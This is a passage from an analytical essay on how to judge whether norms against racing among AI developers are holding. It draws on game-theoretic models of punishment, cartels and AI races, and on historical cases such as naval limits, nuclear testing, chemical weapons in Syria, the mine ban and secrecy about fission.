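They trace the collapse partly to drift. When hardly anyone defects, a player who would never punish does exactly as well as one who always would, so average vengefulness can fall by chance. If defections then resume, too few players punish them. When defections are rare, the ones that occur are also the hardest to see. If a defection has a 1 per cent chance of being noticed, a player who lets it pass loses at most 18 × 0.01 × 9, or 1.62, points on average, even if everyone is fully vengeful. Punishing it would lose the player 2 points, so the player does better by letting it pass.

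Neither measure would detect this drift, because vengefulness could fall from 0.9 to 0.1 without any breaches. After a long period like that, survey questions about a hypothetical breach would be more useful than either measure.

The metanorm's success also depended on rather arbitrary choices. A player can gain at most 3 per round by defecting, but can lose up to 171 for it and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the cost of punishing bystanders and the penalty by ten, the norm quickly collapsed. They think the smaller numbers are more realistic, and quote two other researchers' remark that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about it. Other equally reasonable rules for copying successful players also changed the results considerably.

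By contrast, the norm held in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10. The larger temptation led players to take slightly more visible risks, which gave others more chances to catch bystanders who didn't punish, so vengefulness stayed high. In the prisoner's dilemma, a larger temptation makes restraint harder. The result requires players who punish offenders to punish bystanders just as readily, and Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without that link. A norm that people occasionally break and reliably enforce may be in better condition than one that nobody has tested for years, but it would be rash to conclude that fiercer competition strengthens norms among AI companies.

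### Retaliation when nobody has cheated

In Axelrod's games, players can tell when another player has defected. Developers are often less certain, because they can see a rival's launch but not the safety work behind it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high.

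Each firm in their model sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price could mean that a firm has secretly overproduced or that customers are buying less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, then for a fixed period they all produce as much as they would without an agreement, after which they go back to limiting production.

If the trigger and the length of the retaliation are well chosen, no firm ever cheats. The firms know this, so when the price falls, they can infer that demand is weak. They still retaliate, because otherwise a firm could overproduce without risking a price war, and restraint would no longer be in its interest.

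Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices. In any normal week, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger, which sets off ten weeks of retaliation. Normal periods last 40 weeks on average, so a price war starts about once a year and the industry spends about a fifth of its time in one, although nobody has cheated. Green and Porter argue that these price wars may hold the cartel together, whereas many economists would have taken them as a sign that it kept breaking down. They suggest that an American railway cartel of the 1880s worked in roughly this way.

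An AI developer might launch a model surprisingly early because its engineers found a quicker way to run the planned tests. Its rivals, unable to tell this from corner-cutting, might shorten their own tests for three months and then return to full testing. A breach count would show a sudden wave of racing, but the agreement might be as strong as before. An episode of racing is more likely to be temporary retaliation, rather than the collapse of a norm, if it follows a suspicious event, ends without a new agreement, and resembles the course of earlier episodes.

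AI meets only some of the four conditions that Green and Porter list for their model. The information that firms use to monitor one another must be an imperfect guide to conduct, which is certainly true of launches. Information about the industry, other than each firm's own output, must be public, which is only partly true of AI. The industry must be stable over time, and AI isn't. Firms must also be unable to single out a suspected cheat. In AI, developers can criticise one company and customers can leave it, so there is less need to punish everyone at once.

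The harm is different too, because a price war costs a cartel some profit and benefits its customers, while three months of careless AI development could injure people who had no part in the dispute. Retaliating by racing would therefore be a poor way to enforce a norm even if it worked.

Retaliation may not be temporary either. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory test of this theory and a related one. The results gave some support to both, but permanent price wars fitted the participants' behaviour better than the temporary ones for which the theories are known. An observer who sees AI developers begin to retaliate should not assume that they will stop.

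### Models of an AI race

Other researchers have modelled contests that, unlike the games so far, give a large prize to the first developer to reach some goal.

#### What rivals know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works and a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

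A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter μ represents how much capability matters relative to taking risks. When μ is large, a team gains little by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. The teams know nobody's capability, or only their own, or everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

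| Teams | μ | Enmity | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams not to know any team's capability, including their own. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, but with a lead of 1 or more it can choose complete safety. More information doesn't always make things worse, though. In the last row of the table, where enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information, because a team that knows only its own low capability takes risks without knowing whether it needs to.

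This is not a reason for outsiders to stop examining developers, because the information in the model is about capability, not safety, and the teams move only once, so none can respond to a rival's carelessness. If they could, information about one another's safety work might make enforcement possible. The model is more useful as a warning against judging a norm's strength by counting breaches. It contains no norms, yet the winner's safety level can fall because a new team enters or a rival catches up. Real developers could cut more corners for the same reasons without caring any less about the norm.

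#### The gap between leader and laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that respond to each other over many rounds. Each can pay for research, which may produce useful discoveries but may also cause accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to transformative AI, a breakthrough that brings lasting benefit to the first state to make it and lasting harm to the other.

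The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard gives up research and the leader shares one older discovery for every new one it makes. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing. Paying the laggard in money would not work as well, because once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

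A bargain is sometimes easiest to reach when the laggard is hopelessly far behind. But if ordinary AI advances are valuable enough, a distant laggard will do research anyway, and a leader with little to fear from it won't share. In one numerical example of what Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect, both states accept the bargain only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader would.

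In this example, a laggard that makes one extra discovery could start a race even if neither government's opinion of racing had changed. An observer should therefore check whether the distance between the competitors has changed before blaming a new breach on a weaker norm. The model is also relevant to the assistance norm, under which a laggard stops competing and helps the leader. In the model, the laggard stops only because it gets something in return and can start again if the leader cheats. OpenAI's old promise to assist a careful rival included neither of these terms.

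#### Pledges with penalties

Companies might instead sign a voluntary pledge and penalise signatories that break it. Stafford and Trager contrast their approach with that of Han and colleagues (2020), who use an evolutionary model to study the trade-off between safety and research. In such a model, as in Axelrod's, successful strategies spread. Stafford and Trager object that this model assumes natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. In their view, deploying a new technology always carries some risk, and a failure harms the other players too.

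A pledge not to cut corners needs a penalty large enough to deter cheating and a benefit large enough to make companies sign. Suppose that cutting corners gains a company 3 and that others detect a broken pledge 30 per cent of the time. A penalty of at least 10 is then enough to make signatories keep their word, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. But the company could also refuse to sign, cut corners and face no penalty. Signing is worthwhile only if it brings a benefit of at least 3, perhaps because customers trust signatories more. If that benefit is only 1, the company does better by not signing, and raising the penalty to 50 won't change that.

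Signatories might then comply perfectly and penalise one another severely while everybody else raced, so an observer should also record who refuses to sign and who withdraws. If people also penalised outsiders for cutting corners, that would suggest the promise had become a norm.

#### Whether anyone should want to win

All these models assume that winning is worth something. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, question this for a race between states to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every mental task. They take two assumptions from those who favour racing, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They then argue that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating, for three reasons:

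1. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or thought it could win the race itself.
2. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. A decisive advantage would require a very rapid jump in capability, which is when losing control is most likely in theory, and a race leaves less time to prepare for it.
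3. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power at home, probably more than a democracy could survive.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone and races only if it expects the other to. The main task is then to verify that neither state is racing.

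Holding back can still require a great deal of trust. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at R = 3, racing while its rival holds back at T = 2, mutual racing at P = 1, and holding back while its rival races at S = 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that its rival will. But if losing the race would be a catastrophe and S is −5, it needs to be about 86 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which is doubtful if the same companies, chips and general-purpose models serve both. A government that wants to dominate others, and not just to survive, might also rank T above R again.

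Even so, their argument changes how to interpret a breach. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state races because it hopes to gain from the other's restraint, and the threat of punishment can deter it. In a trust dilemma, it races because it fears the other will, and punishment may confirm that fear. An offer to admit inspectors could then be a better response than a penalty, but a form that recorded only criticism and sanctions would leave it out.

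### A prize that ends the game

The threat of punishment deters racing only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. If two players know that they will meet exactly ten times, neither can be punished after the tenth round, so both race in it. Their choices in the ninth round then cannot affect the tenth, so they race in the ninth as well, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

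Not knowing when the game will end prevents this. In Stafford and Trager's numerical example, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each round, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the decisive one. If only the leader does research, the game has a 4 per cent chance of ending in each round. The states also give each round 95 per cent of the weight of the one before. If we apply these numbers to the prisoner's dilemma and ignore anything that happens after the game ends, δ is 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.75 for T = 9.

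If the players come to believe that each round has a 25 per cent chance of being the last, δ falls to about 0.71 and they race. Even if they have enforced the norm for years, they now have less to lose by breaking it. Believing that the next breakthrough will be decisive might also raise T, which would make restraint even harder. And the winner may be too powerful for anyone to punish. A good record of responding to ordinary breaches is therefore weak evidence of what developers would do when a decisive breakthrough seems close.

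Whether AI has a final prize is disputed. Arbel and Tokson argue that an early leader would struggle to keep its market. If they are right, commercial competition could continue indefinitely, which would make the repeated games more relevant. But developers who expect a decisive breakthrough may race towards it even if none exists.

In the models, everyone also agrees about what counts as defection, while real developers argue about whether a shortened test was a breach. The players in Axelrod's games are equally able to hurt one another, but among AI companies, a chip supplier might be able to stop a developer's work while criticism from a small competitor might have no effect. If only two of the eight other developers can impose a penalty of 9, and each has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a breach, the expected loss is at most 1.8. A breach that gains 3 is then still worthwhile, even if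 all eight object to every breach they see.

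## How the two measures perform on arms control

In Axelrod's games, players can lose the will to punish long before breaches become common. We can look to history to see whether anyone could notice this in real life early enough for it to be useful. Arms control is a good test because its norms applied to rival governments with strong reasons to break them, and historians know how most cases ended.

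A fair test must use only what outsiders knew at the time, because the warning signs of 1934 are easy to find once you know about 1941. For each case, the test therefore assumes a careful observer who keeps two records. In one, she counts the breaches she knows about. In the other, she fills in the form for responses, including the breacher's excuses and any open rejection of the norm. She then forecasts whether the norm will be weaker in five to ten years, which is long enough to distinguish a lasting decline from a bad year.

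These five cases can show how each record misleads, but they are too few to show how often either gives the right forecast, particularly as they are famous partly because something went wrong.

### Naval limits and Japan's exit

In 1922, five naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to the smaller warships of Britain, the United States and Japan.

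Some ships were heavier than the treaty allowed, as Downs and colleagues describe, but rival navies detected little of this at the time. An observer in 1933 who counted known breaches would have found very few and predicted that the norm would last.

Her record of responses would have worried her more. Many Japanese naval officers thought that a fleet three-fifths the size of America's could not defend the country, and that the ratio was an insult. In November 1930, a few months after the government signed the London treaty, a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. By 1934, the navy had forced several senior pro-treaty officers to retire. That year, Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. Both countries refused, and in December Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty.

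Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty allowed this, so a count of breaches would have missed the most important event. In 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, and the following year Britain and the United States raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan went to war with both countries in December 1941, seven years after giving notice.

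Japan's rejection of the naval limits was probably only a symptom of a change in its aims. That change was already plain, since Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. But a symptom can still be a good warning. The case suggests adding a line to the form to record lawful exits and the departing state's stated reasons.

### Nuclear testing, 1958 to 2026

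The norm against nuclear testing began as separate promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which stopped testing from November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. No treaty bound them, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. Since then, governments have broken this norm, or the broader one that grew out of it, on three main occasions.

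| Breach | The breacher's account | Response | Five to ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union resumes testing in September 1961. | It blames Western threats over Berlin, and French tests. | The United States resumes two weeks later. The UN General Assembly appeals to the Soviet Union not to explode its largest bomb. | All three countries keep to a 1963 treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water, but often test underground. |
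| India and Pakistan test in May 1998. | India points to China, and Pakistan points to India. | The UN Security Council condemns both. The United States and others impose sanctions. | Neither has tested again. |
| North Korea tests six times from 2006 to 2017. | It says it has to deter the United States. | The Security Council condemns the tests and repeatedly adds sanctions. | North Korea has not tested since 2017, and no other country has openly followed it. |

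#### A bad forecast in 1962

Both measures would have misled an observer in 1962. The nuclear powers exploded 178 devices that year, the most in any year, so the breach count suggested that the norm against testing no longer held. The responses to breaches were hardly more encouraging. The United States, the most powerful critic of the Soviet tests, had resumed its own within two weeks, and the Soviet Union had exploded its largest bomb three days after the UN's appeal. Yet in August 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty that was stricter than their earlier promises in one respect, because it was legally binding.

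The treaty probably came about partly because radioactive fallout had alarmed the public in many countries, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and the terms let them continue testing underground. Someone who recorded the protests and the continuing negotiations, as well as the American tests, might have kept some hope but would have found it hard to justify a confident forecast.

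The 1961 case also shows that imitation can have different motives. The United States may have resumed nuclear testing because it no longer cared about the norm, or because it didn't want to be the only one restrained. In the second case, it would stop again if the Soviet Union did, and in 1963 it did stop, at least above ground.

#### What condemnation did after 1998

By 1998, nuclear testing had become much less common. According to Rusten's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026), all five recognised nuclear powers had declared moratoria by the time they signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force.

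The response to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests would have given a better forecast than the number of explosions. Two countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers had tested within three weeks of each other, which looked like the start of a trend. But condemnation was nearly universal, both governments soon declared moratoria, and the trend stopped. The penalties may have contributed little to this, since the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001 and had agreed by 2008 to sell India civilian nuclear technology. India and Pakistan may also have stopped because they had learned what they needed from the tests.

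North Korea's case was different, because it kept testing despite the sanctions. An observer who took the strong response as a sign that North Korea would stop would have been wrong five times, but she would have been right to take it as a sign that other countries would not follow. Responses to a breach seem to be better evidence of what others will do than of what the offender will do.

#### Threats to resume

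In October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His government accuses Russia and China of secretly carrying out very small nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, notes that nobody has independently confirmed these accusations. The data on a suspected Chinese test in 2020 are inconclusive. The monitoring network could miss a very small explosion, and inspectors can't visit a suspected site at short notice until the CTBT is in force.

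In December 2025, it was still unclear what policy change would follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, indicated that Trump had been serious and that the country was ready for small tests to match the alleged ones. Yet in October 2026 Kimball still said that no state was openly violating the treaty, so a count of confirmed breaches would have shown no erosion of the norm.

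The responses are more worrying. On 31 October 2025, the United States for the first time cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the nuclear test ban treaty and the testing moratorium, the Arms Control Association reported. Russia had already withdrawn its ratification of the treaty in 2023. In September 2026, its foreign ministry said that it still observed its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

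The American position accepts part of the norm, because it objects to secret testing by others. But it claims an exception for any country that believes its rivals are testing secretly. If every nuclear power used that exception, an unproven suspicion would be enough to release them all from the norm. This resembles Green and Porter's model of a cartel, in which firms retaliate after a fall in price that may have been caused by something other than cheating.

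There is also evidence on the other side. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called even contemplating new tests dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In a 2024 survey cited by the Arms Control Association, 75 per cent of Americans supported the moratorium. The American government has also tried to find out whether other countries are testing secretly. It set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a hidden nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*), and it has pressed China for visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). These efforts suggest that the government still cares whether others test, though it would also want to know about a rival's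 weapons for its own defence.

It is too early to say which record will be the better predictor this time, but if testing resumes, the responses will have been the only public warning.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to launch the treaty and then secretly broke it. Its weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly did civilian research.

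In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. In 1985, a breach count would have included one disputed case, and the record of responses would have shown a few American accusations and much doubt. An observer using either measure might reasonably have concluded that nearly everyone was complying.

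Better categories would not have helped, because nobody can respond to a breach they don't know about. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Even then, the British and American governments mostly raised the matter in private, so for a time outsiders could not observe the response either. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

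The norm survived the disclosure. Ten years later, more states had joined the convention and no government claimed a right to biological weapons, although negotiations on inspections had collapsed in 2001. The Soviet cover story is also evidence that the norm was widely accepted, since Soviet leaders evidently expected other governments to object. But the norm had done very little to restrain them, and it may even have made cheating more attractive, because a country that keeps such weapons gains more when its rivals have destroyed theirs.

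Secrecy also affected what the Soviet scientists believed about others. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had thought the Americans were cheating too. In Bicchieri's terms, their empirical expectations were low, and the treaty provided no inspections that might have corrected the mistake. AI developers who can't see one another's safety work could make the same mistake about their rivals.

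### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin landed in Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, and the American government put the toll at more than 1,400. The norm against using such weapons was nearly 90 years old, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use in war. Syria's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels, but never claimed it was entitled to use poison gas.

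The first response was unusually forceful. The United States threatened air strikes, then dropped the threat when Russia helped arrange for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its arsenal. By the summer of 2014, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left the country. An observer filling in the form that June would have recorded wide condemnation, serious consequences for Syria and stricter obligations, and would probably have forecast that the attacks would end.

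The chemical attacks did not end. Government forces had already begun dropping chlorine, a common industrial chemical, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 missiles at the airbase the attack had come from. After a chlorine attack on Douma a year later, American, British and French forces struck several sites.

The Global Public Policy Institute, a research institute in Berlin, has counted more than 300 chemical attacks in the war. Others count fewer because they require more evidence for each case. If 300 is roughly right, military punishment followed about 1 attack in 150. Those odds alone would deter a government only if it feared the punishment about 150 times as much as it valued an attack. But attacks that killed many people at once were more likely to draw missile strikes, which gave the Syrian air force a reason to prefer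 smaller ones.

Other penalties had limits too. In 2017, Russia used its veto to end the investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after Ghouta, but this was a small penalty for a government fighting for survival.

Between five and ten years after Ghouta, the condition of the norm was mixed. Members of the convention had made the rules stricter by giving its inspectorate the power to identify perpetrators. No government defended chemical warfare, and Syria still denied using chemical weapons. But chemical attacks had killed hundreds more Syrians, and in 2018 a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in an attack that Britain blamed on Russia.

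The breach count was the better predictor of Syria's own behavior, since the chlorine attacks that began in 2014 were a fair guide to the next four years. The record of responses was the better predictor of how the wider community would behave, which continued to treat the attacks as wrong. It would also have predicted Syria's behavior better if the observer had recorded the penalty for each attack separately, because she would have seen how rarely there was one. Syria could tolerate the condemnation as long as it had a protector on the Security Council.

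### The withdrawals from the mine ban

Finnemore and Sikkink used the ban on anti-personnel mines as an example of a norm that spread very quickly. In 2025 and 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Ottawa Treaty, which established the ban, citing the growing threat from Russia. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The last was Poland's, which took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

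Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty while it was fighting Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) points out that the treaty doesn't allow this, and that Ukraine has since produced and used mines while still bound by it.

A breach count would include Ukraine but not the other five, because the treaty allows members to leave if they give notice. Yet the other five challenged the norm more seriously. They argued that the ban should no longer bind them at all, even in peacetime, while Ukraine claimed an exception for one war.

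They also plan to act on it. The Landmine Monitor, an annual report by campaigners for the ban, found that Poland intended to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland would start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). If Poland had secretly kept a few thousand mines, it would have had to deny having them, and give them up if anyone found out. Open rejection lets a government build factories and train soldiers, and gives neighbouring governments an argument they can use too. Secret cheating can be just as dangerous, as the Soviet programme was, but it does less to persuade others that the rule is wrong.

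The share of members that left the mine ban depends on which members are counted. Human Rights Watch counts 162 members after five departures and three new arrivals, so there were 164 before, and about 3 per cent of them left. But of the six members that belonged to NATO and had a land border with Russia, all except Norway left. Most of the other members had little reason to want mines, so their continued membership doesn't show how firmly they would keep to the ban under threat.

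These moves have drawn criticism but apparently few penalties. Canada and the UN rejected Ukraine's suspension, Global Rift reports. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states to "recommit" to ending the use of mines, according to UN News' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International objected that nobody had produced data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*. It is hard to find a sanction or cancelled contract that any of the five faced for leaving.

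Zimmermann and colleagues found that norms tend to weaken once challengers dispute their validity, and these withdrawals will be a useful test of that finding. Their explanations for why challengers dispute a norm fit this case less well. None of the five withdrawing states is a great power, and their main complaint was about Russia, a neighbour that never accepted the ban, not about unfair procedures. Fear of Russia seems to have been enough to make them withdraw.

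Nobody can yet say how the norm will look in the 2030s. If countries far from Russia leave, that would suggest the argument for leaving has spread beyond those facing the threat. There is some evidence that it won't spread that way: Lebanon, one of the three new members, joined in the middle of a conflict.

### Do great powers give up weapons they need?

These norms lasted longest where governments could do without the forbidden act. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) go further in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, arguing that great powers have never clearly agreed to hold back a militarily important technology unless they had a substitute for it. Smaller states have accepted such limits, for instance by renouncing nuclear weapons, but they could rely on a great power for protection, and a great power has no comparable protector.

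Three treaties might seem to refute this, and Emery-Xu and colleagues answer each:

- The Biological Weapons Convention covered weapons that could harm the side using them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts thought at the time that biological weapons would add almost nothing. The convention has no system of verification because its members did not believe that one was possible. They signed anyway because violations would not have been a critical threat to their security.
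- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in space, but it limited deployment, not development, and hardly anyone then thought that weapons in space would be effective.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles that would not have worked well enough to change the balance of power. When they began to look practical, the United States withdrew.

#### Testing the claim

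Nuclear testing mostly supports the claim. In 1963, underground tests were a ready substitute for tests in the air. After 1992, the United States could replace explosions with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, partly because it had so much data from earlier tests. It had carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests, according to Giacomo's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. India had carried out only one test before 1998, so simulations were a much poorer substitute for India.

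The Washington treaty is harder to explain. In 1922, the battleship was the main measure of naval power, yet the leading navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of them and accepted a limit on the size of new ones. They put money into cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers instead, but a cruiser could not yet do a battleship's job. The navies may have accepted the sacrifice because their rivals made it too. If two navies with 20 battleships each go down to 10, neither becomes weaker compared with the other. A mutual limit can therefore partly make up for the lack of a substitute.

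This shows that great powers have slowed an arms race in a weapon they considered vital. They kept to the main limits for fourteen years, until one of them was no longer willing to accept its place in the ratio. It doesn't refute Emery-Xu and colleagues, because the navies only limited their battleships and didn't give them up.

The mine withdrawals suggest that governments can change their minds about whether a substitute is good enough. Poland had done without anti-personnel mines for years before deciding it needed them. Portal Obronny cites military experts who say that a series of other barriers, not anti-personnel mines, held up Russian troops in Ukraine. If they are right, Poland gave up the ban even though it had a substitute, so fear may matter as much as the military facts.

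The claim is also hard to test fairly. When a government gives up a weapon, a critic can usually point to an alternative it kept, or say that the weapon was never very powerful. A fairer test would ask what military planners thought before the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues do this for biological weapons by citing the British analysts, but it is harder to do for every treaty.

The absence of an example is a good reason for pessimism, but it is not strong proof that restraint is impossible. If great powers had seriously tried to restrict an irreplaceable weapon five times, and each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success, there would still be about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that all five would fail.

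#### What it implies for AI

The claim counts most heavily against the military norm, under which governments would not seek decisive advantage through AI. If AI becomes as useful to armed forces as many officials expect, they will have no substitute for it in planning campaigns, finding weaknesses in enemy networks and speeding up weapons research. There is no clear precedent for a government giving this up when a rival might not. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent is to limit the number of countries that have the technology and agree on norms for its use. That would leave the leading countries free to compete with each other.

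The norm against cutting corners requires developers to give up much less. A developer that finishes a ten-week safety test can still launch its model, so its substitute for a hasty launch is a later one. It can accept the delay if a rival would only win some of its customers in that time, but if it believes that ten weeks could decide who dominates the industry, or the world, it may conclude that it has no substitute for launching now.

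Pacing is more like the naval treaties. If the leading developers all slowed down by the same amount, none would fall further behind, but those already behind would stay there. In Japan, the strongest opposition came from officers who thought the ratio made their country permanently inferior. A company or country that is behind in AI might openly object to pacing for the same reason while complying perfectly.

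Much also depends on whether the rewards for going further eventually shrink. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their nuclear warheads once each was sure it could retaliate after an attack, because one more warhead then added little. Nobody knows whether the rewards for advancing AI will shrink in a similar way. If they do, restraint should become easier with time, and breaches made while the rewards are greatest would be poor evidence about what follows. If each advance makes the next one more valuable, the temptation to race will keep growing, and a norm that held in 2026 may be much harder to keep a few years later.

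## How the two measures perform on civilian and dual-use technology

Governments were the main actors in all five weapons cases, but companies and their scientists build frontier AI. Norms among scientists and firms may fail in different ways, so this section repeats the test on four technologies where scientists, companies or space programmes led development. The observer again asks what the norm was, who broke it, how they explained it, how others responded, and whether the norm was weaker five to ten years later.

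### Secrecy about nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In January 1939, news spread among physicists that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject, so that Germany could not use their results.

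This proposed norm went against an older norm of publishing results. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" and held that publication was basic to scientific morality. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, but said only that a cable would follow if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

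Szilard and his friends tried again at the end of March. They proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate. Joliot called the idea "very reasonable" but too late, then cabled that he would publish. On 22 April, his group reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The Columbia group also published its results.

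The American government's official account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that was already in print. Weart found that Joliot also refused because he believed in openness, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. The last two are competitive reasons, but his objection to secrecy seems to have been sincere.

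By the summer of 1940, American physicists were withholding nearly all their important results on fission, although an observer using either measure in late April 1939 would have concluded that the norm had already failed. At that point, the two leading groups had both published, and other researchers had mainly responded to the French paper by imitating it. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, without realising that it was relevant to a bomb, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Within weeks, the committee controlled which fission papers appeared, without any government involvement.

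The war had changed people's minds. As German troops were overrunning France, the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. An observer could not have predicted this change from anything the physicists did in April 1939. Breit also made restraint easier by planning to publish the papers later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. In June 1940, an observer would have made a better forecast from responses than from breaches, because revealing papers were still appearing but readers had started to object.

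The secrecy probably mattered, even though it came late. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly kept the measurement to himself. German scientists concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable and gave up on it.

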